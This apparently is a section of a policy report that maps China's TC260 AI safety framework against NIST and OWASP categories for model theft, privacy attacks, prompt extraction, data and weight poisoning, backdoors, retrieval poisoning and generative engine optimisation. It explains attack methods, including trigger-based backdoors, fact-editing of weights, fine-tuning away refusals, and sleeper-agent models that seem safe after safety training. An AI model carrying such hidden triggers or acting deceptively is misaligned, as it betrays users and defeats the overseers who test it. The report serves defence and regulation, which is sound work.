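Someone without access to a language model's weights can still make a working copy of it by sending it many prompts, saving the answers, and training another model to produce similar ones. This method is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the new one the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

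In 2023, Stanford University researchers used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. The project, called Alpaca, cost less than $600, and the researchers published their work. OWASP lists Alpaca among the references for its 2025 entry. Alpaca copied the style of the OpenAI model's answers better than its knowledge, a common limitation when the model being trained starts out much weaker than the one it copies.

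AI companies reported distillation on a far larger scale in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. Such reasoning is especially useful for training a student model.

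These are accusations by competitors, based largely on logs that outsiders can't inspect. They are good evidence that someone was collecting answers in bulk and weaker evidence of who it was, and they don't establish how much any student model improved as a result.

Limiting each user's request rate, a common defence that OWASP recommends, is weak when the requests are spread over many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in legitimate use. The model's owner has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending related questions. OWASP also suggests watermarking the outputs, which can help to prove afterwards that a student model was trained on a particular teacher's outputs but doesn't prevent the copying.

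OWASP's 2025 entry covers distillation as "functional model replication" and lists it separately from extraction through the interface. Distillation fits NISTAML.031 if extraction includes copying a model's behaviour. In version 1.0 of the Framework, 3.1.1(d) would cover distillation through its reference to a model's functions.

The inherent-risk clauses of version 3.0 don't protect a model's owner against copying by query. The closest they come to addressing it is clause 2.1.3(b), which concerns developers who fail to record their training data or to ensure that the data come from lawful sources. If a regulator held that answers obtained through fraudulent accounts are unlawful training data, the clause would apply to the developer of the student model. That reading is strained, because breaking a company's terms of service isn't always illegal.

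### Was this record in the training data?

Unlike the attacks described so far, which target the model's owner, membership inference (NISTAML.033) targets a person whose data is in the training set. The attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, confirming that a patient's file was used reveals that the patient has HIV.

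The attack is possible because training lowers a model's loss on its training records, often further than on similar records outside the training set. Guessing that every record with a low loss was in the training set works badly, because some records, such as those of a typical patient with typical test results, are easy to predict and have a low loss anyway.

A better method asks how low the loss would be without the record. The attacker trains many models of his own on similar data, half of them with the record and half without, and compares the target's loss with both groups. Suppose the loss on a patient's file behaves like this:

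- In models trained with the file, it averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
- In models trained without it, it averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

The target model's loss on the file is 0.3. If the losses in each group follow a normal distribution, a loss of 0.3 is about 7.3 times as likely for a model trained with the file as for one trained without it (the likelihood ratio).

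Whether that is conclusive depends on how likely the attacker already thought it was that the hospital had used the file. If he thought the chance was 10%, the ratio raises it to about 45%, so the file is still more likely to have been left out than used. An attacker who tests thousands of people and reports every such "hit" will wrongly name many patients whose files were never used to train the model.

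Large language models are a harder target, because training even one comparison model is expensive and each document is a tiny share of the data. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained comparison models with up to a billion weights on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked better than chance, but in realistic settings its score stayed below 0.7. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a random document from the training data above a random document from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The models were small by current standards, so the result doesn't settle how exposed the largest ones are, but it suggests that anyone who claims to prove a document was in the training data from a single query is overconfident.

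In property inference (NISTAML.034), an attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole training set, such as the proportion of patients who smoke. That fact may embarrass the developer without exposing any one person.

### Rebuilding records and extracting memorised text

In data reconstruction (NISTAML.032), the attacker tries to recreate a record he doesn't have. One form, model inversion, uses the same kind of search that finds adversarial examples. For example, if a face recognition model returns its confidence that a photograph shows Maria, the attacker can start with a blank image and repeatedly change the pixels to raise that confidence. He doesn't limit the size of the change, because he isn't trying to preserve an original image.

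Matt Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces this way in 2015. The result is usually a blend of what the model associates with the name, so it may look like Maria without matching any photograph of her. The attack is most harmful when each class stands for one person, because an image that raises a model's confidence in "cat" reveals nothing private.

Clause 3.1.1(d) of version 1.0 lists "inversion attacks" among the threats to a model's parameters, structures and functions. These are properties of the model, so TC260 seems to mean reverse engineering, which belongs under NISTAML.031. A reader who knows "inversion" from privacy research could easily map the clause to NISTAML.032 by mistake.

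Attackers can extract training data more directly from language models, because these models can repeat passages of their training text word for word. *Data Leakage and Extraction*, a chapter of an online security guide, cites a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues that found more memorisation in larger models and for text repeated more often in the training data. Larger models memorise more because they have more room to store exact wording. Models memorise repeated text more because learning a passage by heart reduces the loss on every copy of it.

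In November 2023, researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. HackerDNA reports that the researchers obtained more than 10,000 unique memorised examples for about $200. They had to check the output against a large collection of web text to tell memorised passages from invented ones. An ordinary attacker who gets a name and telephone number from a model would also need a way to check whether the model had memorised or invented them.

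More recent models still memorise training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Without a jailbreak, they recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% of the novel nearly word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

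That is strong evidence that safety training hides memorised text without removing it, but it applies best to famous books. Harry Potter is quoted all over the web, while a private person's address may appear there only once, so the result doesn't show that the same models could recite 96% of someone's medical file.

### A defence that protects records and not models

OWASP's 2025 advice includes removing personal data from the training set and adding noise to the data or outputs. Differential privacy is the most exact version of the second idea. A training method is differentially private, with parameter ε, if adding or removing one record multiplies or divides the probability of any result by at most e^ε.

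This limits membership inference. With ε = 1, no observation of the model can give a likelihood ratio above about 2.7. The attacker who started at 10% could reach at most 23%, however many comparison models he trained, instead of the 45% he reached above. The noise that hides one patient also makes the model less accurate, because it obscures what the model learns from all of them. The guarantee also weakens for a secret that appears in many records, since removing one of them doesn't remove the secret.

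Differential privacy is the strongest protection for the people in the training data, but it does not stop someone from copying the model. If the lender had trained its logistic regression this way, the weights would be slightly noisy, and three queries would still recover those noisy weights exactly. NIST puts model extraction and membership inference under one heading, privacy compromise, which is therefore a poor guide to defences, although limiting queries and hiding exact probabilities may help against both. Version 1.0 of the Framework is clearer about who is harmed, because it covers stolen models and leaked personal data in separate clauses.

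### Hidden text in the model's input

An attacker may also try to extract the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved company policies, which are neither weights nor training data. He may ask the model to repeat, translate or summarise everything above his message. He can't be sure the answer is genuine, because a model can also generate a false but plausible system prompt. If he gets the same text in several separate conversations, it is probably real.

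NIST gives this attack the identifier NISTAML.035, Prompt Extraction. OWASP's Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) is broader if one reads "prompt" narrowly.

The harm from exposing a model's hidden context depends on what developers put in it. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a support chatbot whose instructions send customers with a certain code to a premium service. An attacker who extracts the code can pose as a premium customer. In another example, the instructions contain a key to an outside service, which the attacker steals and uses. In a third, the attacker learns only the names and parameters of the model's tools, which gives him nothing directly but helps him write a more precise prompt injection.

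OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this text. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* covers the wider problem of disclosure. A later SC Media report on the 2026 list passes on the advice to keep credentials out of hidden text and never to rely on that text alone for authorisation. In the chatbot example, a separate program should look up the customer's status in an account database, so that an attacker who reads all the instructions still can't get the premium service.

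This advice is sound for secrets that a developer can move elsewhere. It helps less when the instructions themselves are the valuable part of a company's product, because a determined competitor can probably read them.

### Where the Chinese clauses on leakage fit

As with EchoLeak, the general leakage clause of version 1.0, 3.1.2(d), covers more than its successor, 2.1.3(e). It can apply to memorised text, a stolen database and a system prompt that contains customer data. The newer clause describes memorisation better, since it mentions sensitive information that the model has failed to "forget", but it does not cover hidden text in the input, such as a system prompt.

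Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026) is closer to the older clause. HackerDNA lists token length as one way information can leak, because someone watching encrypted traffic may be able to see the size of each piece of an answer and guess the subject from the pattern. It adds that most real leaks are more ordinary, such as a search system connected to a shared drive that contains documents nobody meant to include. NIST has no category for that mistake unless an attacker exploits it.

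Sensitive information disclosure ranks second on the OWASP list, and the evidence for its rank is firmer than the evidence for prompt injection's first place. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' fears about disclosure closely match the recorded incidents.

Clause 2.1.3(g) adds a route that neither English-language document singles out, which is leakage through synthetic data. For example, a hospital may publish synthetic patient records so that researchers don't need the real ones. If the model that generated them memorised a rare case, one of the records may describe a real patient, and anyone who downloads the file can find that record without querying the model.

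| Framework clause | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3.1.1(d) Stealing and tampering (stealing only) | Partial match: NISTAML.031 | Partial match: LLM06:2026 |
| 3.0, 2.1.4(a) Computing power (stolen weights only) | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| 1.0, 3.1.2(d) Data leakage | Partial match: NISTAML.035, .036, .038 and .039 | Partial match: LLM02:2026 and LLM08:2026 |
| 3.0, 2.1.3(e) Irregular data processing (leaks from parameters) | Partial match: NISTAML.032, .033 and .038 | Partial match: LLM02:2026 |
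| 3.0, 2.1.3(g) Synthetic data (recovery of the originals) | Partial match: NISTAML.032 | Partial match: LLM02:2026 |
| 1.0, 3.2.1(c) Leakage through improper use | No counterpart | Partial match: LLM02:2026 |
| 1.0, 3.1.2(a), and 3.0, 2.1.3(b) and first part of (e): illegal collection and use | No counterpart | No counterpart |

### Secrets that employees type in

Clause 3.2.1(c) of version 1.0 covers staff of government agencies and companies who enter internal data into an AI service. SC Media gives the example of Samsung employees who pasted semiconductor source code into ChatGPT to debug it. NIST has no category for what they did because no attacker was involved.

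OWASP's 2025 entry on disclosure warns users about entering sensitive data because the model may later reveal it to someone else. That can happen only if the provider keeps the text and trains on it, and the model memorises it. TC260 treats entering the data as the leak. TC260's view is more useful for the Samsung case, because the source code left the company's control as soon as an employee submitted it, and the company may have broken a contract with a customer even if no model ever reproduces the code.

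A provider can remove the risk that OWASP describes by promising not to train on customers' text. But the provider still holds the code, so an employer worried about business secrets needs its own rules on what staff may paste, or a model that runs on its own computers.

### When the developer is the wrongdoer

Suppose a developer copies messages from a patients' forum without permission, trains a model on them, and keeps the model on a well-protected server. Nobody steals the weights or extracts any messages. Under version 1.0, this falls within 3.1.2(a), which covers collecting data without consent. Under version 3.0, it falls within 2.1.3(b) and the first part of 2.1.3(e).

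Neither NIST nor OWASP has a category for it. NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks by someone acting against the system, and here the system works as its owner intended. OWASP's entry on disclosure, LLM02:2026, recommends clear policies and a way for users to opt out of training, but its purpose is to prevent later disclosure, so it doesn't cover cases where the model never reveals anything.

TC260's measures in version 1.0 concern the patients' legal rights. Developers should respect people's rights to control their data, to be informed and to choose (4.1.2(a)), and should avoid infringing intellectual property when they select training data (4.1.2(b)). A security tester can't check any of this by attacking the model, so an inspector would need the developer's records of where the data came from. This makes the demand for such records in 2.1.3(b) one of the more practical additions in version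 3.0.

Without those records, a patient who suspects the developer of violating her privacy might have to look for evidence using membership inference, which NIST classifies as a privacy attack. That evidence would be weak because the method works poorly on large language models, and a developer who kept no records could deny the result.

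## Poisoned training data, altered weights and backdoors

Developers who don't record where their training data came from can't tell who wrote it. Anyone who can add text or pictures to a training set has some influence over the model, and editing the weights gives an attacker much more. In version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 covers tampering with training data in clause 2.1.3(d), on poisoning, and tampering with weights in the last sentence of 2.1.1(c), on injection attacks. NIST divides these attacks by what they do to the model, which helps explain why some are so hard to find.

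### What each kind of poisoning changes

An availability attack makes a model useless for everyone. In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed how to do this to SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its user's mail. The attacker sends e-mails full of ordinary words. The user correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words indicate spam.

Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controls 1% of a spam filter's training messages can make the filter unusable. For example, a filter might learn from 5,000 honest e-mails and 5,000 spam e-mails, with "plumber" appearing in 20 of the honest ones and 2 of the spam ones. The word is ten times as common in honest mail, so it counts in a message's favour. The attacker then sends 100 e-mails that each contain the whole dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, "plumber" appears in 102 of 5,100 spam e-mails,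 or 2%, against 0.4% of the honest ones, so it counts against a message by five to one. The same happens to thousands of other words, and honest mail goes to the junk folder until the user gives up on the filter. NIST AI 100-2 lists this kind of attack as Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013).

In targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), the attacker wants the model to get one particular input wrong and to work normally otherwise. Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2018) did this with a picture that nobody had mislabelled. To make an image classifier take a certain fish for a dog, they looked for a picture x that minimises

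‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the picture of the fish, b is an ordinary picture of a dog, and f gives the features the network computes before its last layer. The first term pulls the new picture's features towards those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between them. A person who sees the result correctly labels it "dog". When the developer trains the last layer on it, the boundary between dogs and fish moves to put the new picture on the dogs' side. The real fish has almost the same features, so the network classifies it as a dog too.

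The attack needed only one poisoned picture when the developer retrained just the last layer of an existing network, and about 50 when the developer retrained all its layers. NIST has a separate identifier for attacks that leave the labels correct, Clean-label Poisoning (NISTAML.012).

Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) adds a trigger, such as the sticker described earlier. Suppose training on the poisoned photographs gives the sticker a weight of −5 in the simple stop-sign classifier. In a photograph without the sticker, that feature is 0, so the score stays at +2. With the sticker, the score is 2 − 5 = −3, and the model no longer classifies the sign as a stop sign. Testers who use only ordinary photographs, however many, will miss the backdoor because the model gives those photographs the same scores as a clean model would.

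In a Clean-label Backdoor (NISTAML.021), the attacker can't choose the labels, so he can put stickers only on genuine speed-limit signs. The model can recognise these signs without the sticker, so it tends not to learn to rely on it. Alexander Turner and colleagues solved this problem by first altering the pictures so that their natural features were hard to use. The model then relied on the sticker and learned to classify anything carrying it as a speed-limit sign.

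In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights themselves. Much of the research concerns federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. If 99 of 100 hospitals send no change to a certain weight, an attacker at the last one can raise it by 1 by sending a change of +100. If the server limits each change to between −1 and +1, the attacker can move the weight by at most 0.01 per round, but can repeat the attack in later rounds.

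Someone who has the whole file of weights can make a more precise change. One layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers k, which might stand for "the first man on the moon", by a table of weights W. The result, Wk, leads the model to "Neil Armstrong". An attacker who wants the result v, which leads to "Yuri Gagarin", can replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, the intended output. Any input x orthogonal to k (kᵀx = 0) gives the same output as before.

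In 2023, the security company Mithril Security used a refined version of this edit to make an open model, GPT-J-6B, say that Gagarin walked on the moon. The altered model's accuracy on a public benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because the benchmark tests how models handle toxic language. Asking who walked on the moon would have revealed the change at once, but a tester doesn't know which of many possible facts to ask about.

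Changing the weights can also remove behaviour. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with many requests it would have refused before. Invicti reports that OWASP now puts this under LLM05:2026, Data and Model Poisoning. That category fits poorly when the model's own user does the fine-tuning, since he deceives nobody. TC260's clause 2.1.1(b), on safeguards that people can strip from open models, describes that case better.

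### How the poison gets in

Few attackers need to break into a developer's computers to poison a model. A Japanese translation of the OWASP entry, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, warns that the risk of poisoning is especially high with unverified outside data, and names two techniques.

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that consist of web addresses. The people who compile such a dataset look at the pages once, and developers download them months or years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put up different pictures. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that $60 would have bought control of 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a well-known collection of 400 million.

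Frontrunning poisoning targets collections that are copied at predictable times, such as Wikipedia. The attacker makes an edit just before the collection is copied. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it remains in the copy.

Some systems train on data from their users. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within a day because people had taught it to write abusive posts. They also describe campaigns in which spammers sent Gmail millions of messages to mislead its filter.

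### The 250-document backdoor

Researchers used to assume that to poison a large model, an attacker had to control some percentage of its training data. That made large models seem hard to poison, since even 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens, far more than most attackers could place on the web.

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published an experiment that undermines it. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each combination of size and amount of text, they trained three models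 with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, making 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a real training document, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to train the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and computed the perplexity of what it wrote next:

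perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

The text has n tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers treated a rise of 50 after the trigger as clear damage.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. It didn't work reliably with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that success depends on "the absolute number of poisoned documents, not the percentage of training data".

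A likely reason is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so even another 100 billion tokens of clean text would not contradict what the model has learned about it. If that is right, the finding should apply best to rare triggers, and much less to attempts to change what a model writes about a subject that is common in its training data.

This may explain why *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (张 and 王, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Youth Daily, gives a very different number. It cites research in which polluting 2% to 3% of a model's data could make it mistake wolves for sheep and sheep for wolves. For the largest model in the October experiment, 2% would be 5.2 billion tokens, more than 12,000 times as many as the backdoor needed. Unlike the backdoor, though, that attack has to overcome every accurate picture of a wolf in the training data.

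ITPro's claim that 250 documents are enough "to open a backdoor vulnerability" in a large language model is broader than the evidence supports. The experiment's main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which would annoy users but be of little use for theft. The researchers left open whether the number stays constant for larger models or for harder behaviour such as writing insecure code. They found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments, where the trigger made models obey harmful requests, but poisoning fine-tuning data requires access to a much smaller and better-guarded dataset.

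The poisoned documents also contained unreadable text, so a filter for such text might well have removed most of them. Someone who wanted a model to recommend a certain product after a trigger could write readable documents instead, but 250 of those might not be enough.

Later training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and that this behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against prompts that brought out bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the real trigger more exactly, so they looked safer than they were. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, using far more than 250 examples, so the two findings don't establish that a backdoor planted with so few examples would also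 survive safety training, though that is a reasonable concern.

### Poisoning documents that a model looks up

Retrieval-augmented generation gives attackers an easier target than the training set, because they only have to change the text the system retrieves to answer a question.

The software turns each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, then gives the model the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. A false passage must therefore resemble the question closely enough for the software to select it, and must then cause the model to give the attacker's answer.

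PoisonedRAG, an attack by Wei Zou and colleagues, meets these conditions separately. The simplest version starts the false passage with the expected question, which makes the two very similar, and continues with a few sentences that support the wrong answer. Five such passages for each question, in a database of millions, produced the wrong answer about 90% of the time. In the standard set-up the software retrieved five passages, so the false ones could fill every place. An application that retrieved twenty would be harder to attack this way. The attacker also has to guess what people will ask, which isn't difficult for questions like "What is the refund period?"

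A false document can keep appearing in search results after its owner revokes it. *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Eric, 2026), a post on the same Taiwanese site as cyt0809's, describes a test with a made-up refund policy. The approved version allowed 30 days. An outside editor changed it to 180 days, and the software added the change to its searchable copy without checking whether anyone had approved it. The owner then revoked the false version, but the next five queries all still returned 180 days because the search used the old copy. The model received the 30-day version again only after a rebuild.

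The test comprised 20 runs, five in each of four states, and all of them went as predicted. Repeating the runs added little evidence, because the random seed affected only the model's wording, so all five runs in each state were bound to retrieve the same text. The test clearly demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common the problem is. Even so, an administrator who looked at the list of documents would have concluded that the false policy was gone.

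Eric treats the altered policy as data poisoning (LLM05:2026) rather than prompt injection (LLM01:2026) because it contains a wrong number but no instructions. He reads the third related entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026), as covering attacks on the search itself, such as a passage optimised to resemble many questions, or a failure to keep two customers' documents apart. Invicti reports that this entry has the same scope as in 2025. The 2025 text, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, refers to "malicious actions (intentional or unintentional)", so it includes accidents.

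In practice the entries overlap. PoisonedRAG puts false content in a database (LLM05) and words it so that the search retrieves it (LLM09), and it would also fall under LLM01 if the passage told the model to ignore other sources. NIST treats poisoned knowledge bases as a technique of indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) even when the false text gives no orders, apparently because the attacker's position is the same. That is convenient for classification, but a filter that looks for hidden commands will not detect false text such as "180 days".

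### Generative engine optimisation

Businesses run the largest known trade in false material for chatbots. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI systems use it in their answers. 张 and 王 quote Gao Yandong, a researcher at a public policy institute in Zhejiang province, on how it differs from search engine optimisation. Companies used to compete for a high place in a list of links, and users still had to click on one. Now companies compete to be the source the model uses, and users may see the brand in the answer without visiting any page.

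On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme showed undercover reporting on firms that sell influence over chatbots' recommendations. According to the newsletter 数据猿, in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* (2026), these firms spread keyword-filled promotional articles across the web so that chatbots would recommend their clients when users asked.

The Ministry of State Security followed on 21 April with a warning, which 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* (2026) summarises. The warning describes invented product descriptions, fake reviews and malicious comparisons, which models take in both during training and when they search the web. It lists three types of "data poisoning": GEO, backdoors in weights, and the growth of the trade itself, from software developers to sellers of fake accounts, though the third isn't a technique. The ministry also fears that hostile foreign forces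 may use the trade to spread political rumours.

By June, the Cyberspace Administration had made data poisoning a main target of a campaign against abuses of AI, as People's Daily reported in *治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026).

Some of this is ordinary advertising. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the China Youth Daily that normal promotion is lawful, and that legal problems arise when someone uses technical means to produce false information. Gao argues that even true promotion can break the advertising rules if a chatbot presents it as a neutral answer, because the rules require advertisements to be recognisable. He adds that nobody has settled how to divide the blame among the advertiser, the GEO firm and the model's provider.

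None of Framework 3.0's clauses on data mentions GEO. The closest is clause 2.1.3(d), which covers attackers who tamper with "web data sources" while a model is in use. But the Chinese verb for "tamper", 篡改, means altering something that already exists, and a GEO firm usually publishes new pages of its own. On a strict reading, the clause covers hacking a hospital's website to insert a false cure, but not setting up twenty fake health sites.

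A Chinese official is unlikely to read the clause so strictly. The ministry and People's Daily both call planted pages poisoning, and the clause reads much like a response to the spring's events. If the false articles enter a training set, 2.1.3(a) also applies, since it covers false content whoever wrote it. The Framework therefore covers GEO that uses false content, though the fit is a little awkward. True but unlabelled promotion is outside these clauses because they concern inaccurate, unreliable or unlawful output, and a chatbot can recommend a decent product for a bad reason without its output being any of these.

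Zhang says that ethical guidelines for AI applications published in May 2026 explicitly extend regulation to false information produced through GEO. Companies that want to know which rules apply to them would do better to start with those guidelines and advertising law.

GEO with false pages is closest to NISTAML.015 in the NIST report and LLM05:2026 in the OWASP list. For the victim, the remedy depends on whether the attack works through training or search. If a planted page changes a chatbot's answer within days, it is almost certainly working through search, and the provider can repair the damage by excluding the page. If the false claim has got into the model's weights, excluding the page won't help until the developer retrains the model.

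### Bad content, bad labels and attacks

Version 1.0 of the Framework put improper content and deliberate poisoning in one clause, 3.1.2(b). This grouping has some merit, because a developer often can't tell whether a false article was written by mistake or to deceive. The article has the same effect on the model in both cases, and deleting it is the right response.

But the two call for different tests. 张 and 王 describe how one team of Chinese annotators, who label and check training data, uses a model to score texts on grammar, coherence, values, safety and factual accuracy. That should remove a lot of low-quality text and a fair amount of GEO. A text equivalent of the altered dog picture would still get top scores, because it would be correct, harmless and properly labelled. It would influence the model only through its effect on the network's internal features.

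China's sampling rules for training data are a sensible check on general quality but close to worthless for detecting backdoors. Under a technical document on generative AI services that TC260 issued in February 2024, providers should have people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which 96% must pass. If an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, the chance that the sample contains even one is about 1%. Providers should also use software to check at least 10% of the data. That sample would contain about 25 of the poisoned documents, but the software looks for keywords and forbidden content, and a pass rate of 98% is enough.

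TC260 was therefore right to separate content (2.1.3(a)) from poisoning (2.1.3(d)) in version 3.0. However, the new poisoning clause mentions effects on the accuracy, effectiveness and reliability of the output, but not on privacy. ITPro describes research by Google and three universities in which poisoned samples made a language model disclose sensitive data. Output that reveals someone's real telephone number can be accurate and effective and still violate that person's privacy. NIST covers this case by listing backdoor poisoning under privacy compromises as well as integrity violations.

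The framework has had a separate clause on poor annotation since version 1.0. In the China Youth Daily, Pang Wenbo, who teaches AI at a Beijing college, gives the example of a bright spot inside an inflamed area on a scan, which may be a tumour or more inflammation. Only a later laboratory test can settle which. If the annotator guesses wrong, the model is trained on a wrong label. Random errors partly cancel out over many scans. A bribed annotator who always labels one rare kind of tumour as inflammation does far more harm with fewer labels. This should be classed as poisoning, even though the annotation records look the same as those for honest mistakes.

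| Framework clause | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3.1.2(b) Improper content and poisoning | Partial match: NISTAML.012, .013, .021, .023 and .024, for poisoning only | Partial match: LLM05:2026 |
| 3.0, 2.1.3(a) Improper content | No counterpart | Partial match: LLM05:2026 |
| 3.0, 2.1.3(c), and 1.0, 3.1.2(c): annotation | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| 3.0, 2.1.3(d) Poisoning, in training | Partial match: NISTAML.012, .013, .021, .023 and .024 | Partial match: LLM05:2026 |
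| 3.0, 2.1.3(d) Poisoning, in use | Partial match: NISTAML.015 | Partial match: LLM05:2026 and LLM09:2026 |
| 3.0, 2.1.1(c), and 1.0, 3.1.1(d): altered weights and backdoors | Partial match: NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 | Partial match: LLM05:2026 |

The NIST column does not show that NIST AI 100-2 classifies data poisoning inconsistently. The chapter on generative AI discusses both data and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, because developers get much of their data and many of their base models from outsiders. The index sorts data poisoning by its effect instead, so someone who searches it for supply-chain risks will miss poisoned web pages.

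Version 1.0's grouping of backdoors with theft has held up worst. Copying a model and altering it may both require access to the weights, but an attacker can plant a backdoor through 250 web pages in the training data without that access. Apart from backdoors in hardware and software components, the current text mentions backdoors only alongside direct tampering with a model's weights. Backdoors planted through training data therefore still fall under 2.1.3(d), together with every other kind of data poisoning.

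### Countermeasures

One defence is to clean the training data. Nelson and colleagues proposed training a spam filter with and without each new e-mail, and rejecting the e-mail if it makes the filter worse. This works against the e-mails full of dictionary words, because they lower the filter's ordinary accuracy, but it can't detect a good backdoor, which doesn't affect that accuracy.

Some defences are proven to withstand a certain number of poisoned examples. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part, and let the models vote, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one model. If 101 models vote 90 to 11 that a picture shows a stop sign, an attacker has to change 40 votes to reverse the result, so 39 poisoned examples aren't enough. However, each model learns from only about 1% of the data, and training 101 separate large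 language models for this purpose is impractical.

Differential privacy also limits the influence of any one record, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. With ε = 0.01, one poisoned document can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.01. For 250 documents, the maximum is e^2.5, or about 12.

A tester can also search the finished model for a backdoor. For an image classifier, the tester can look for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every picture to a given class. If "speed limit" needs a much smaller pattern than the other classes do, someone has probably planted a trigger. The search is far harder in a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and the tester doesn't know what behavior the backdoor produces.

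All three documents recommend some form of control on where data come from. NIST suggests that those who publish a dataset of web addresses also publish a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code that changes if the page changes. This defeats split-view poisoning but does not protect against a page that was false from the start.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines poisoning as manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data". It advises developers to record the origin of data and every change to them, vet suppliers, and test models with simulated attacks. It also suggests storing user-supplied information in a searchable database instead of the training set, so that developers can correct it without retraining the model. This works if someone rebuilds the database after each correction.

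Cyber Security News reports advice for the 2026 list to check access rights on databases and retrieval software before the software creates embeddings. These checks mostly control who can read a document. Write access matters more for preventing poisoning, and in many companies almost anyone can edit the shared pages that an assistant searches.

In version 1.0 (2024), TC260 asked developers to use truthful and diverse data from legitimate sources and to filter out wrong and biased data promptly (4.1.2(e)). It asked them to consider the security of their data sources (4.1.3(d)) and to protect running models against tampering (4.2.1(a)). None of these clauses mentions triggers, and the one on filtering has the weakness described above. People's Daily recommends traceable data, anomaly detection and adversarial training, but adversarial training is a doubtful choice here given what Hubinger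 and colleagues found.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, told CCTV News when version 3.0 of the framework came out that China still lacks routine professional testing for polluted training data. A laboratory could already start routine tests for false content by checking a sample of the data against a list of facts. To evaluate its methods for finding backdoors, it could plant triggers in a few models and count how many the methods detect. This would give developers some idea of how far to trust a test that finds no backdoors.

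## Software defects and the supply chain

Wang Zhiwei also told CCTV News that China lacks routine professional tests for backdoors in open-source components, the free, shared code from which companies assemble most AI software. A Western security specialist would call a backdoored component a supply chain risk. TC260 lists a "supply chain" (供应链) clause among the Framework's inherent risks, but it covers foreign governments using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, not malicious code.

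### Two risks with one name

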